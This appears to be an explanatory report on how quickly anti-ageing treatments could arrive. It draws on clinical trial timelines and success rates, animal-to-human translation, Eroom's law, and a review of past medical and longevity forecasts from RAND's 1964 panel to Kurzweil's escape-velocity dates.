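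The effects seen so far are also too small to check easily. In a Swiss trial of 777 older people, taking omega-3 supplements for three years lowered clock readings by about three to four months. The larger VITAL trial, with nearly 26,000 Americans, did not find that the supplements reduced deaths. The results are compatible because, under the Gompertz law, a person three or four months younger has only a 2% to 3% lower risk of death, too small a difference for even VITAL to detect.

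To trust an ageing clock as a substitute for survival, researchers would need several treatments whose effects on the clock match their effects on how long people live. They could look for this in blood stored from large trials that counted deaths, such as SELECT. If a clock met this standard, a trial of an ageing drug could take a year or two instead of a decade. The most useful treatments to test would be those with large effects on human survival, but researchers have very few of them.

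## How long new treatments take and how often they fail

If a mouse experiment this year revealed a good drug against ageing, its developers would still have to take it through the same process as every other new medicine. Records of tens of thousands of earlier attempts give a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in comparable past cases.

Researchers first test a candidate drug in cells and animals. If it looks promising and reasonably safe, a company tests it in people in three phases. Phase 1 mainly checks safety, usually in a few dozen people. Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works against a particular disease, usually in a few hundred patients. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group, often thousands. The company then asks a regulator such as the FDA to approve the drug, and the decision usually takes about a year.

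### How long each stage takes

*Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) analysed 406,038 trial records from 2000 to 2015. The median trial lasted 1.6 years in Phase 1, 2.9 in Phase 2 and 3.8 in Phase 3, which adds up to 8.3 years. Cancer drugs spent a median of 13.1 years in trials, and drugs for other diseases about six or seven.

Companies also lose time between trials, while they analyse results and plan the next one. Including those gaps, the median time in clinical development was 10 years in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). It had fallen to 8.9 years in 2024, but the 2025 increase erased that improvement. Recruiting patients took 16.3 months, up from 14.9, and the gaps between trials grew by three months, according to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends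 2026* (2026).

The research that comes before the trials usually takes much longer. McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017), in *Timelines of translational science*, studied the 138 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2014. For each drug they counted the scientific papers about its target, the molecule in the body that the drug acts on. For 102 of the drugs, the number of papers followed an S-shaped curve, growing exponentially and then more slowly. At the median, the exponential growth began in 1974, human trials started about 28 years later, and approval came 36 years after the growth began. The FDA approved none of the drugs before research on the target had begun to slow. Drugs that entered trials before the slowdown took an average of 11.5 years to win approval, compared with 8.5 for the others.

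Studies that measure from a later starting point find shorter lags. Two earlier studies measured the time from a key discovery to a drug's arrival on the market and found lags of 22 and 25 years. McNamee and colleagues used starting dates that were on average 12 years earlier than those in one of these studies, which explains most of the difference in lag.

In a 2008 *Science* paper, Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis, John Ioannidis and colleagues studied treatments that a very highly cited study had reported to be effective between 1990 and 2004. They traced each treatment back to the first paper or patent that described it. The median lag between that first description and the highly cited study was 24 years, and the middle half of the cases ranged from 14 to 44, according to Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research*. The median was about 17 years for treatments whose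 benefits held up, and 44 for those that later studies contradicted or found to be less effective. The researchers concluded that people should be especially wary of claims that an old substance has a large new benefit. That warning applies to several substances popular in longevity research, such as metformin, which doctors have prescribed since the 1950s.

All these studies looked only at treatments that succeeded, so they don't measure how many failed. In all of them, a treatment typically arrived about 25 years after the discovery behind it. At that pace, a treatment based on a discovery made in 2026 would arrive around 2050, when someone now 40 will be 64. Treatments based on targets that biologists have studied since the 1990s, including rapamycin's target mTOR, could come much sooner.

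### The odds of approval

Researchers have to follow discoveries from the start to count how many never become treatments. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003) followed 101 findings, published in leading journals between 1979 and 1983, that explicitly promised a new treatment or means of prevention. By October 2002, 27 had led to a published randomised trial and 19 to a favourable one. Regulators had licensed treatments based on five, and doctors used only one of those widely. Findings that had not led to a human study within 10 to 12 years rarely did so later.

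Ioannidis, in *Materializing research promises*, suggested that the basic science may have been less mature than it seemed. Biologists at the time studied one or a few pathways, but most common diseases involve many. He also noted that findings co-authored by a company scientist were far more likely to reach a trial. That could be because companies fund their own discoveries, or because they choose better discoveries to pursue.

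Drugs that reach human trials have already passed many of these hurdles, but most still fail. Wong and colleagues found that 13.8% of programmes entering Phase 1 ended in approval, where a programme is one drug tested against one disease. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) gives about half that rate, 6.7%, for 2014 to 2023. The table compares the two studies' results for some of the main groups of diseases.

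| Disease area | Wong and colleagues, 2000–2015 | Chancellor, 2014–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All diseases | 13.8% | 6.7% |
| Cancer | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| Brain and nerves | 15.0% | 5.3% (neurology), 8.8% (psychiatry) |
| Heart and circulation | 25.5% | 6.0% |
| Metabolism and hormones | 19.6% | 14.8% (metabolic), 5.4% (endocrine) |
| Autoimmune disease | 15.1% | 9.3% |
| Infectious disease | 25.2% | 8.4% |

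Most of the gap comes from different ways of counting. Trial records are incomplete, and if a drug had a Phase 1 and a Phase 3 trial on record but no Phase 2, Wong and colleagues assumed it had passed Phase 2. The older method, which Chancellor's company uses, calculates a success rate for each phase from the recorded moves from one phase to the next, then multiplies the rates together. When Wong and colleagues applied it to their own data, their 13.8% fell to 6.9%. The higher figure could be too high if failed programmes are more likely to be missing from the records, and the lower one is too low if successful programmes are. A range of 7% to 14% is a fair summary.

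The success rate also depends on whether researchers count drugs or each use of a drug. If a company tests one drug against five cancers and wins approval for one, counting each use gives a 20% success rate, even though the drug reached patients. When Wong and colleagues counted only the leading use of each drug, the success rate rose to 21.6%.

In Chancellor's data, 47.3% of programmes pass Phase 1, 28.0% of those pass Phase 2, and 55.0% of those pass Phase 3. Regulators then approve 91.8% of the applications. Most drugs therefore fail before regulators decide on an application, because they don't work well enough in patients, cause harm, or no longer look profitable.

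The same method gave a success rate of 10.4% in 2014, 9.6% in 2016 and 7.9% in 2021, so the odds seem to have worsened. Chancellor attributes part of the decline to companies looking for signs of benefit as early as Phase 1 and stopping weak drugs sooner. That saves money, but it should have raised success rates in later phases, which instead fell slightly. He also points to the growing share of cancer drugs and to companies taking on hard diseases such as Alzheimer's. IQVIA, which runs trials and sells health data, calculates the rate differently. The IQVIA Institute's *Global Biopharma R&D Boasts Increased Funding, Productivity and Product Launches in 2023* reports a rise to 10.8% in 2023, the highest rate since 2018. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that the industry-wide rate did not change in 2025, although AI-assisted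 programmes at small companies did better in Phase 1.

Wong and colleagues found that programmes were almost twice as likely to succeed if they used a biomarker, such as a mutation in a tumour, to choose patients (10.3% against 5.5%). This advantage disappeared when they included trials designed to evaluate a new biomarker. Ageing clocks are still being evaluated as biomarkers.

### How well animal results predict human ones

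An ageing drug that has worked only in mice is at an earlier stage than any of these programmes. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) collected 122 reviews covering 367 treatments for 54 diseases. Among treatments first tested in animals more than ten years earlier, 50% had reached some kind of human study, 40% a randomised trial and 5% approval. For the treatments that reached each stage, the median times from the first animal study were 5, 7 and 10 years respectively.

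The ten-year figure is less encouraging than it looks. It rests on only 14 approved treatments, and treatments that will take 25 years mostly haven't had time to appear in the data. In nearly a third of the cases with a human study, the first animal experiment came after the first human one, so the idea can't have started with the animal work.

Ineichen and colleagues also found that positive animal results agreed with positive human results 86% of the time, which seems inconsistent with a 5% approval rate. Part of the explanation is that effects shrink. Across 37 stroke treatments, the benefit fell from animal experiments to early trials and again in Phase 3. In one cancer therapy, tumours regressed in 80% to 100% of animals and in 0% to 24% of patients. Researchers had often tested stroke treatments on young, healthy animals, whereas most stroke patients are old and have several illnesses.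 Experiments on ageing avoid that mistake when they use old mice, but a mouse in a clean cage on a fixed diet still differs greatly from an old person taking six medicines.

Injury treatments also often fail. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* examined 1,257 studies of treatments in injured rodents and found that 20% led to human trials. Of 83 drugs with known outcomes, regulators approved three as new drugs for the use tested in the animals, and another four with some qualification.

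### Why each new drug costs more

Drug research has also become far less productive per dollar. The number of new drugs the FDA approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved roughly every nine years between 1950 and 2010, a total fall of about a hundredfold. In 2012, Jack Scannell and colleagues called this "Eroom's law", with "Moore" spelled backwards, because computer chips improved at a similarly steady pace over the same decades. By one estimate that McNamee and colleagues cite, each approved drug now costs $1.4 billion in direct spending, including the failures, or $2.6 billion with the cost of capital.

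The fall in productivity is strange because the tools of drug research improved greatly. DNA sequencing became many thousands of times cheaper, and robots could test vast numbers of chemicals. Scannell gives two main explanations in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*.

One reason new drugs often fail is that old drugs are good and cheap. When a patent expires, the price often falls to about 10% of the original, but the drug still works as well. Generic drugs made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and now make up more than 90%. A company that wants to sell a new blood-pressure pill has to beat excellent pills that cost almost nothing. Companies therefore move to diseases that earlier researchers failed to treat, where they are more likely to fail too.

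The other explanation concerns the animals and cell cultures that researchers use to choose drugs. Scannell argues that testing many drugs matters less than having models that correctly rank how well drugs would work in patients. Infected animals were good models for antibiotics, so researchers found good antibiotics and then had less reason to look for more. The diseases that remain, such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancers, mostly have poor models. Doctors in the 1950s and 1960s could also try drugs on patients in ways that would horrify people now, which was probably a fast way to learn.

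Ageing is an odd case under this theory. No cheap generic drug against it exists, so a company would face little competition. But nobody knows how well tests of lifespan in mice predict which drugs will work best in people, because no drug has yet been shown to slow human ageing. If mice turn out to be a good model, ageing research could be unusually productive for a while, as antibiotic research once was.

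The decline stopped around 2010. The FDA had approved 20 to 30 new drugs a year for decades, and that number has since roughly doubled. *The endless frontier?* treats this as a real recovery and points to the use of biomarkers to match cancer drugs with patients. But Scannell calls the rise modest beside the earlier fall and notes that each new drug now has fewer eligible patients, partly because companies have turned to rare genetic diseases, for which scientists can build good models. IQVIA Institute counted 79 new drugs launched worldwide in 2025 and expects launches to level off at 70 to 80 a year for the next five years.

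Eroom's law is less alarming for lifespan forecasts than it seems, because companies kept spending more, so the yearly number of new drugs never fell. They may not be able to increase spending indefinitely, since the industry now spends more on research than it earns in profit. The number of drugs is also a crude measure of progress, because most add little to treatment and a few change medicine.

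### Slow cases and fast ones

Theodore Friedmann and Richard Roblin discussed in *Science* in 1972 how doctors might treat inherited diseases by giving patients working genes. The first approved trial in a child began in 1990. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died after his immune system reacted to the virus that carried the gene. Several children in European trials later developed leukaemia because the new genes had ended up near genes that promote cancer. In 2017, 45 years after the *Science* paper, the FDA approved its first gene therapy for an inherited disease, a rare form of blindness. According to *Forecasting the potential impact of cell and gene therapies in France*, cell and gene therapies that enter Phase 1 have a 10.8% chance of approval, about the same as other treatments.

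Monoclonal antibodies, which are identical copies of one immune protein that sticks to a chosen target, took about half as long. Georges Köhler and César Milstein worked out how to make them in 1975. The first versions came from mice, and patients' immune systems attacked them. Apart from one product against transplant rejection, antibodies had little success until engineers replaced most of the mouse protein with human protein. Rituximab, the first to treat cancer, was approved in 1997. From 2011 to 2020, antibodies and other drugs made by living cells had a 9.1% chance of approval from Phase 1, against 5.7% for conventional small-molecule drugs, according to CPhI Online's *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011-2020*.

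The Covid-19 vaccines based on messenger RNA took about 30 years to develop, although the last step took less than 11 months. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, Moderna injected its first volunteer 66 days later, and Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 2 December. But researchers had first got an animal's cells to make a protein from injected messenger RNA in 1990. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman found in 2005 how to stop such RNA from provoking inflammation, and by 2020 work on related coronaviruses had shown which protein to target and how to stabilise it.

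The speed of the trials had little to do with the vaccine's design. Governments paid for factories before anyone knew the results, so companies could overlap steps they normally take in sequence. Volunteers were plentiful, and so many people were catching Covid that the Pfizer–BioNTech trial, with about 43,000 participants, quickly recorded enough cases for a result (170, with 162 in the placebo group).

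KJ Muldoon was born in Philadelphia in August 2024 with a defect in one gene that stopped his liver from clearing ammonia. The condition kills about half of affected babies. A team led by Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas and Kiran Musunuru took about six months to design a gene editor for his particular mutation, test it in mice and monkeys, and give him the first dose, in February 2025. He could then eat more protein and needed less medication. The team used fatty particles and messenger RNA much like those in the Covid-19 vaccines, and a form of gene editing that David Liu's laboratory at Harvard had introduced in 2016.

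In both fast cases, scientists knew the exact cause and could target it with existing technology. They could see within weeks or months whether the treatment had worked. Waiting was so dangerous that regulators and patients accepted unusual arrangements. The FDA cleared KJ's treatment in about a week because he might otherwise have died.

Ageing meets few of these conditions. Its causes are many and disputed, a longer life takes decades to observe, and a healthy 50-year-old has little reason to accept a risky treatment. These problems can hold up even a drug that already exists. Doctors have been able to prescribe rapamycin since 1999, and it lengthened the lives of mice in 2009, but seventeen years later no regulator has approved it for ageing. The parts of an ageing treatment most likely to be developed quickly are those that resemble KJ's treatment, such as a new gene delivered by a method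 that doctors already trust.

### One mouse result, followed to approval

Suppose a new compound first slows ageing in mice in 2026. The table follows it through development, using the median times and success rates above. It assumes human trials start after five years, as they do for half of such compounds. The gaps between trials total 1.7 years, which is IQVIA's 10 years minus the sum of Wong and colleagues' three phases. Phase 3 lasts six years instead of 3.8 because it has to follow older people until enough of them fall ill or die. The last column gives the age of someone who is 40 now.

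| Step completed | Years needed | Date | Chance of getting this far | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal work, start of human trials | 5 | 2031 | 50% | 45 |
| Phase 1 | 1.6 | 2033 | 24% | 47 |
| Phase 2, with the gap before it | 3.8 | 2036 | 6.6% | 50 |
| Phase 3, with the gap before it | 6.9 | 2043 | 3.6% | 57 |
| Regulator's review | 1 | 2044 | 3.3% | 58 |

The compound has about a 1 in 30 chance of approval, and it would arrive in 2044 if it succeeded. With Wong and colleagues' 13.8% in place of Chancellor's 6.7%, the chance would be 6.9%, or 1 in 14. Ineichen and colleagues followed treatments directly and found 5%, which lies between the two results and is some reassurance that this chain of estimates is reasonable. The 2044 date is approximate because it comes from adding up medians, and a fast compound could arrive ten years earlier. Regulators don't yet treat ageing as a condition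 a drug can be approved for, so the developer might aim at a single disease first and save two or three years.

Suppose ten different compounds show the same promise in 2026, each with an independent 3.3% chance of approval. The chance that all ten fail is 0.967 to the tenth power, or 71%, so the chance of at least one approval is 29%. That rises to 40% if each compound has a 5% chance, and to 51% at 6.9%. With a hundred compounds at 3.3% each, it is 97%.

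This calculation depends heavily on the compounds succeeding or failing independently, which is doubtful. The ten compounds might all act on growth signals, as most successful mouse drugs do, and all rely on the idea that what slows ageing in a mouse also slows it in a person. If that idea is wrong, they all fail. Suppose it has a 1 in 10 chance of being right, and that each compound then has a 33% chance of working. Each compound still has a 3.3% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds falls from 29% to 10%, and with a hundred compounds it is still only 10%. More candidates help much less than the simple calculation suggests unless they work in different ways. Successes would also come in clusters, because the first proven drug would show that the approach works and give rivals a tested way to run their trials.

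Approval also doesn't show how much longer people would live. If a drug slowed human ageing so that death rates doubled with every ten years of age instead of every eight, someone who started it at 40 would gain about eight years on average under the Gompertz law, while someone who started at 60 would gain about four. For a 40-year-old who has to wait until about 60, a single mouse result with a 3.3% chance of leading to such a drug adds about seven weeks of expected life.

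Compounds entering Phase 1 now are five years ahead. Under the same assumptions, ten independent ones would have an even chance of producing at least one approval by about 2039, when today's 40-year-old will be 53.

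## How past medical forecasts turned out

Nobody can yet check forecasts of what medicine will achieve by 2060, but people in the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s made similar forecasts for 2000 and 2020, which can now be checked. How accurate these forecasts look depends partly on who picked them and who decided whether they had come true. Forecasters tend to be generous when judging their own predictions, and critics can make any forecaster look foolish by picking the silliest ones.

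### RAND's panel of 1964

The best-known early attempt was Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), published by RAND, an American research institute. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. The anonymity was meant to stop a good speaker or a famous name from swaying everyone else. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered, half of them RAND staff or consultants.

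The science panel began by listing breakthroughs that its members thought were urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. Over four rounds, about two months apart, Gordon and Helmer reduced a list of 49 items to 31 and asked the members when each had an even chance of happening. For each item, they reported the median date and the range covering the middle half of the answers.

Item 24 on Gordon and Helmer's list was chemical control of ageing that would extend life by 50 years. By the third round, almost the whole panel agreed that this would happen eventually but not within ten years, and disagreed only about when. The items were in order of median date, and the one just before ageing, a direct link between brain and computer, had a median of 2020, so the median for ageing was 2020 or later. The middle half of the panel's dates for an item typically ran from two-thirds to five-thirds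 as many years ahead as the median. For a median of 2020, that means roughly 2001 to 2057. The panellists who expected a drug around 2000 were wrong, and 2020 now looks too early, but those who gave later dates could still be right.

The panel's other medical items had a mixed record.

| Item | Median date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, cheap contraception, such as a pill | 1970 | The FDA had approved a pill in 1960 |
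| Transplanted or artificial organs in common use | by 1984 | Transplants became routine in the 1980s, but no lasting artificial kidney or liver exists |
| Wide, accepted use of drugs that change personality | 1983 | Use of antidepressants grew quickly after Prozac in 1987 |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | Each vaccine still protects against one disease or a few |
| Correcting some hereditary defects by changing genes | 2000 | First clear success in 2000 |
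| Chemicals that make new organs and limbs grow | 2000–2020 | Not achieved |
| Drugs that raise intelligence | 2000–2020 | Not achieved |

The forecast about hereditary defects is the most impressive. In April 2000 a team in Paris reported that babies born without a working immune system had developed one after doctors added a missing gene to their bone marrow cells. A minority of the panel had thought correcting such defects would take longer or never happen, because doctors would have to treat the fetus in the womb, where they could not reach it. The Paris team avoided that problem by treating cells outside the body after birth. The forecast was only about feasibility, though, and the FDA did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until 17 years later.

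The pill was much easier to forecast correctly, since women were already taking it. Some of the other dates were fragile. The median for personality drugs moved from 2050 to 2000 to 1983, while Gordon and Helmer reworded the question between rounds. Across the whole study, the middle range of answers shrank to about five-eighths of its original width when they asked a question again. This agreement is not evidence of accuracy, because the panel members were responding to one another and had learned nothing new about the future.

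Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, looked back at the study for RAND. She counted artificial organs and oral contraception among the successes, and control of gravity and ageing among the things nobody has achieved. Her article is very short and she chose the examples herself, so it gives no success rate. She also does not mention that the method could not uncover unexpected breakthroughs, which is the main weakness of such a list and one that Gordon and Helmer admitted from the start. The 31 items do not include body scanners, cholesterol-lowering drugs or test-tube babies, all of which arrived within 25 years.

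### What people expected by 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published a list of 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Unlike the RAND list, it has been properly scored by outsiders. In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight people with experience in various sciences to rate every item on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?", and counted an item as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better. About 45% passed, according to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016).

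The four best-rated forecasts were about communications, business computers, satellite broadcasting and lasers. Two of the four worst were about human hibernation, one for hours or days and the other for months or years. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the claims on their list. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident, but adds that many items were vague and that nobody asked other experts about them at the time. Without that comparison, it is hard to know whether 45% is a poor or decent result for such bold claims.

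One vaguely worded item is difficult to score because it combined a substantial rise in life expectancy, the postponement of ageing and limited rejuvenation. American life expectancy rose from about 70 to 77 years between 1967 and 2000, but nobody postponed ageing or rejuvenated anyone, so a judge could reasonably mark the item right or wrong.

*Study to Determine the Evolution of Advances in Medical Technology* (Gordon, Mason and Truitt, 1980) collected published medical forecasts for the US Coast Guard, which wanted to know what its medical staff might be using in 25 years. At least fourteen of the forecasts came from a 1977 Delphi panel, and each named a different way to control ageing, or the ageing of one organ, by 2000. The proposed methods included controlling hormones, free radicals, body temperature and a supposed clock in the nervous system. The panel gave two of the fourteen a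 high probability and the rest a medium one, but none has come true.

The failure of all fourteen forecasts is informative even though nobody defined "medium". If it meant only a 20% chance and the forecasts were independent, the chance that all of them would fail was 0.8 to the fourteenth power, or about 4%. The chance was probably higher than that, because the forecasts were not independent. They all assumed that researchers would learn to change the pace of human ageing within 23 years, so they all failed when that did not happen.

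Theodore Gordon, who had run the RAND study with Helmer, forecast in 1977 that treatments acting on the basic ageing process would lengthen lives by the year 2000, at least 20 years earlier than the median forecast of his 1964 panel. Jerrold Maxmen, an American psychiatrist, forecast in 1976 that life expectancy in the United States would reach 95 by 2015, with people staying vigorous for correspondingly longer. Life expectancy was about 73 when he wrote and just under 79 in 2015, a gain of about six years rather than the 22 he had expected.

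Forecasts about particular diseases in the same collection often did better. The cardiologist Eugene Braunwald expected that doctors would greatly reduce coronary artery disease by 2000 by lowering the level of fats in the blood. Statins, which the FDA first approved in 1987, did much to reduce the disease in this way. A 1976 forecast of a successful hepatitis vaccine by 2000 was too cautious, since the FDA approved one against hepatitis B in 1981. Other forecasts failed, such as the prevention of diabetes by 1990, and Gordon and colleagues graded none of them, so these examples don't establish a success rate. Still, Braunwald knew that blood fats were linked to heart disease and that drugs could lower them, while nobody in 1977 had comparable knowledge about ageing.

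### The panels of 2001

*Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations* (Shekelle and Goldman, 2018) is the most careful test of medical forecasting. In 2001, Shekelle and Goldman's team brought together panels of doctors and scientists to forecast innovations over the next 20 years, at the request of the agency that runs Medicare, the American health insurance scheme for older people. Each panel reviewed the research literature, met for a day, and then voted on the chance that each innovation would be in widespread clinical use by 2021.

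In 2017 and 2018 the researchers assembled new panels, which included some of the original members, to grade the forecasts on Alzheimer's disease and cardiovascular disease. The graders rated 10 of the 17 forecasts "close to correct", five "directionally correct" and two "not correct". They also named three innovations that the original panels had missed. Overall, they gave the Alzheimer's forecasts a B+ and the cardiovascular ones a B.

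The high score of 15 out of 17 depends heavily on the grading rules. A forecast counted as close to correct if the panel had thought an innovation unlikely, the innovation still seemed unlikely to arrive by 2021, and researchers were still working on it. The table gives some of the forecasts and their grades.

| Forecast for 2021 | Chance given in 2001 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing Alzheimer's with vaccines or drugs against amyloid | 40% | Close to correct |
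| Slowing established Alzheimer's with vaccines or similar drugs | 30% | Close to correct |
| Prevention that cuts cardiovascular disease by 90% | 40% | Close to correct |
| Magnetic resonance scans replacing catheters for imaging the heart's arteries | 100% | Not correct |
| Pacemakers or defibrillators to control atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) | 50% | Not correct |
| Destroying the tissue that causes atrial fibrillation, using a catheter | 20% | Directionally correct |
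| Transplants of animal organs | 1–3% | Directionally correct |

Animal organs were far from widespread use by 2021, so the forecast of a 1% to 3% chance was about as good as a forecast can be. The graders still gave it a lower grade than the forecast of a 40% chance of preventing Alzheimer's, which received the top grade even though the disease was not prevented either. The forecast of a 40% chance of cutting cardiovascular disease by 90% also received the top grade, although the American death rate from heart disease fell by only about a third between 2001 and 2017.

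The panel gave the five Alzheimer's innovations probabilities of 30%, 40%, 40%, 30% and 40% of arriving by the deadline. These add up to 1.8, so the panel expected about two of the five to arrive, but none did. Based on the panel's probabilities, and assuming the five outcomes were independent, the chance that none would arrive was 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 11%.

Statisticians often judge such forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The Alzheimer's panel scored 0.13, while answering 10% each time would have scored 0.01. The panel was right to be doubtful but should have been more so, so calling its forecasts "close to correct" is misleading.

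One of these forecasts looks better now than it did in 2018. The panel had expected a treatment that would mildly to moderately slow established Alzheimer's, and it defined mild as 20% to 25%. In 2023 the FDA gave full approval to lecanemab, an antibody that clears amyloid and slowed patients' decline by 27% over 18 months in its main trial. The panel was about right on the size of the benefit and a little early on the date. It was half right about the method. Lecanemab grew out of the same idea as the vaccines the panel named, but the panel also named drugs that block the enzymes that make amyloid, and those failed and made some patients worse.

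The cardiovascular panel did better. It gave five innovations a chance of 50% or more, with probabilities that add up to 3.25, and three of the five received the top grade. Its worst mistake was on magnetic resonance scans, the only innovation it gave a 100% chance. The graders thought the panel was right that scans would start to replace catheters but had picked the wrong kind of scan. The panel made a similar mistake on atrial fibrillation, favoring pacemakers over catheter treatment, which doctors now use routinely.

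The difference between the two panels fits the pattern of the 1977 forecasts. In 2001 cardiologists already had many treatments that worked, so they could judge how quickly new versions would spread. Alzheimer's researchers had no treatment that slowed the disease and had to guess whether their main theory was right. Ageing researchers are in a similar position now.

The three missed innovations were scans that reveal Alzheimer's proteins in the living brain, replacement of heart valves through a catheter, and pacemakers that make the two sides of a failing heart beat together. Shekelle and Goldman suspect the panels missed these because the Alzheimer's panel had no imaging expert and the cardiovascular panel had no specialist in catheter procedures. The count also depends on the voting rule, since the cardiovascular graders considered eleven possible omissions and counted only those that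 won a two-thirds majority. Three more came close, including stents that release drugs and a new class of blood thinners, so a slightly lower threshold would have doubled the number missed.

Despite these faults, the panels' forecasts look sensible compared with others published around 2000. Shekelle and Goldman searched for other forecasts from those years and found that most were vague and that the few firm ones tended to be more optimistic than the panels'. Four writers in a leading cardiology journal were far off in predicting both that replacement hearts, either mechanical or from pigs, would be commonplace by 2009 and that heart replacement would be the most common open-chest operation by 2024.

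The team also ran a third panel in 2001, on cancer and the biology of ageing. It is the most relevant one for life extension, but nobody has graded it, because Shekelle and Goldman did not have the resources. Economists on the same project did publish a study in *Health Affairs* in 2005 of what ten promising innovations would cost Medicare, and four of the ten belonged to this field:

- Drugs that cut off a tumour's blood supply were already arriving. The FDA approved the first, bevacizumab, in 2004, and it typically adds months to patients' lives.
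- Cancer vaccines have been slower. The FDA approved one for prostate cancer in 2010, which added about four months in its main trial.
- Drugs that block telomerase, the enzyme with which most cancers lengthen their telomeres, took until 2024, when the FDA approved imetelstat for a group of blood disorders.
- The fourth was a compound that extends the human lifespan, and nobody has one.

### An insiders' forecast for 2008

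In 1988 the magazine *Cryonics* published a long forecast of medicine in 2008 by Mike Darwin and Steve Harris. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them, so both men had a strong interest in medical progress. Darwin had worked in clinical medicine for most of a decade. He began the forecast by reprinting predictions from Kahn and Wiener and inviting readers to laugh at them.

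Several of his and Harris's own predictions were good. They expected keyhole surgery to spread and doctors to use cholesterol-lowering drugs much more widely. They expected antibodies carrying poisons to treat a few cancers by the mid-1990s, and the FDA approved the first such drug in 2000. They also predicted that more people would die of brain disorders as medicine controlled other diseases, and dementia has since risen on the list of leading causes of death.

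The failures were mostly in the areas they cared about most. They predicted that emergency rooms would have units to revive people up to an hour after the heart stopped, that animal organs would be in growing use by the late 1990s, and that the first brain-rejuvenating drugs would be available in the early 2000s. None of this had happened by 2008. Darwin, a specialist in protecting the brain after cardiac arrest, later thought his forecasts on that subject were arguably his worst. He also admitted that while writing he had kept thinking that almost none of it would happen within 20 years, but that he had to come up with something.

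Darwin revisited the article in 2012 with a reviewer who collects old predictions. The reviewer judged it right about rising costs, somewhat right about diagnosis and fairly wrong about everything else. The review did not score each prediction, and at least one verdict was too harsh. Darwin and Harris had predicted antiviral drugs designed from the structure of the enzymes they block. The reviewer could think of only one highly experimental antiviral, but doctors had been using HIV drugs of this kind since 1995, and combinations that include them have saved millions of lives.

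Darwin agreed that he had been wrong about new antibiotics against bacteria. He blamed regulation and fear of lawsuits for much of the delay in the treatments he had predicted, and pointed out that researchers had demonstrated many of them in the laboratory. His explanation is fair in some cases, but success in the laboratory is weak evidence that a treatment would have worked in patients. In 2012 he was still waiting for a drug to protect the brain after cardiac arrest, although many drugs had done so in animals.

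### Dates for the defeat of ageing

Since at least the 1960s, people have been predicting that ageing would be controlled by a particular year. A newspaper of the time reported that a 1968 RAND panel thought a 100-year lifespan likely by 2000 and "clinical control of aging" possible by 2025. Neither happened by its date. The article may have been describing RAND's 1964 study or a follow-up, because its item on artificial organs closely resembles one in that study, and "clinical" may be a slip for "chemical".

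Leon Kass, who worked on the ethics of biology at the US National Academy of Sciences, said in 1971 that some people's useful lives might be 20 to 40 years longer by the end of the century if research went ahead "full tilt". He worried that only the rich would be able to afford it, according to Sullivan, in *Longer life span, mainly for the affluent*. In the same speech Kass discussed laboratory-fertilised embryos and parents who might choose children by sex or other traits, and much of that became possible within 30 years. His forecast about ageing was less accurate. It was conditional, and research on ageing remained a small field, which partly excuses the error, but nearly every forecast of this kind has a similar excuse.

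In the 1970s, optimists wrote that many cautious scientists believed the human lifespan could soon double or triple. Fight Aging!'s *Learning From the Past* recommends reading such passages because their writers have since aged and died like everyone else. In *Reversing Human Aging* (1997), the American doctor Michael Fossel wrote that within two decades people would extend healthy life indefinitely, perhaps doubling it or more. He expected to do this by lengthening telomeres, whereas de Grey's plan for preventing cancer would stop cells from lengthening them. By 2017, no treatment of either kind was in use against ageing.

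De Grey and Kurzweil have given many dates, which makes it possible to follow how their forecasts moved.

| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Kurzweil | More than a year of life expectancy gained each year, within ten years | 2011 |
| 2004 | De Grey | All repairs working in mice in ten years, and perhaps in people ten years later | 2014 and 2024 |
| 2011 | De Grey | Even chance of decisive control of ageing in about 25 years | about 2036 |
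| 2016 | Kurzweil | Escape velocity | 2029 |
| 2018 | Kurzweil | Escape velocity in 10 to 12 years | 2028–2030 |
| about 2019 | De Grey | Escape velocity in 18 years, revised from 20 | about 2037 |
| 2021 | De Grey | Even chance of escape velocity | 2036 |
| 2024 | Kurzweil | Escape velocity, in his book *The Singularity Is Nearer* | 2030 |
| 2025 and 2026 | Kurzweil | Escape velocity | about 2032 |

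Between 2001 and 2016, Kurzweil's forecast date for longevity escape velocity moved 18 years later, so it was further away in 2016 than in 2001. The date has moved by only about three years since 2016. If he keeps to 2032, the forecast will soon be easy to check. The encyclopedia article *Longevity escape velocity* gives his 2018 forecast, Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) gives the 2024 date, and MIT News and Gefen give the latest ones.

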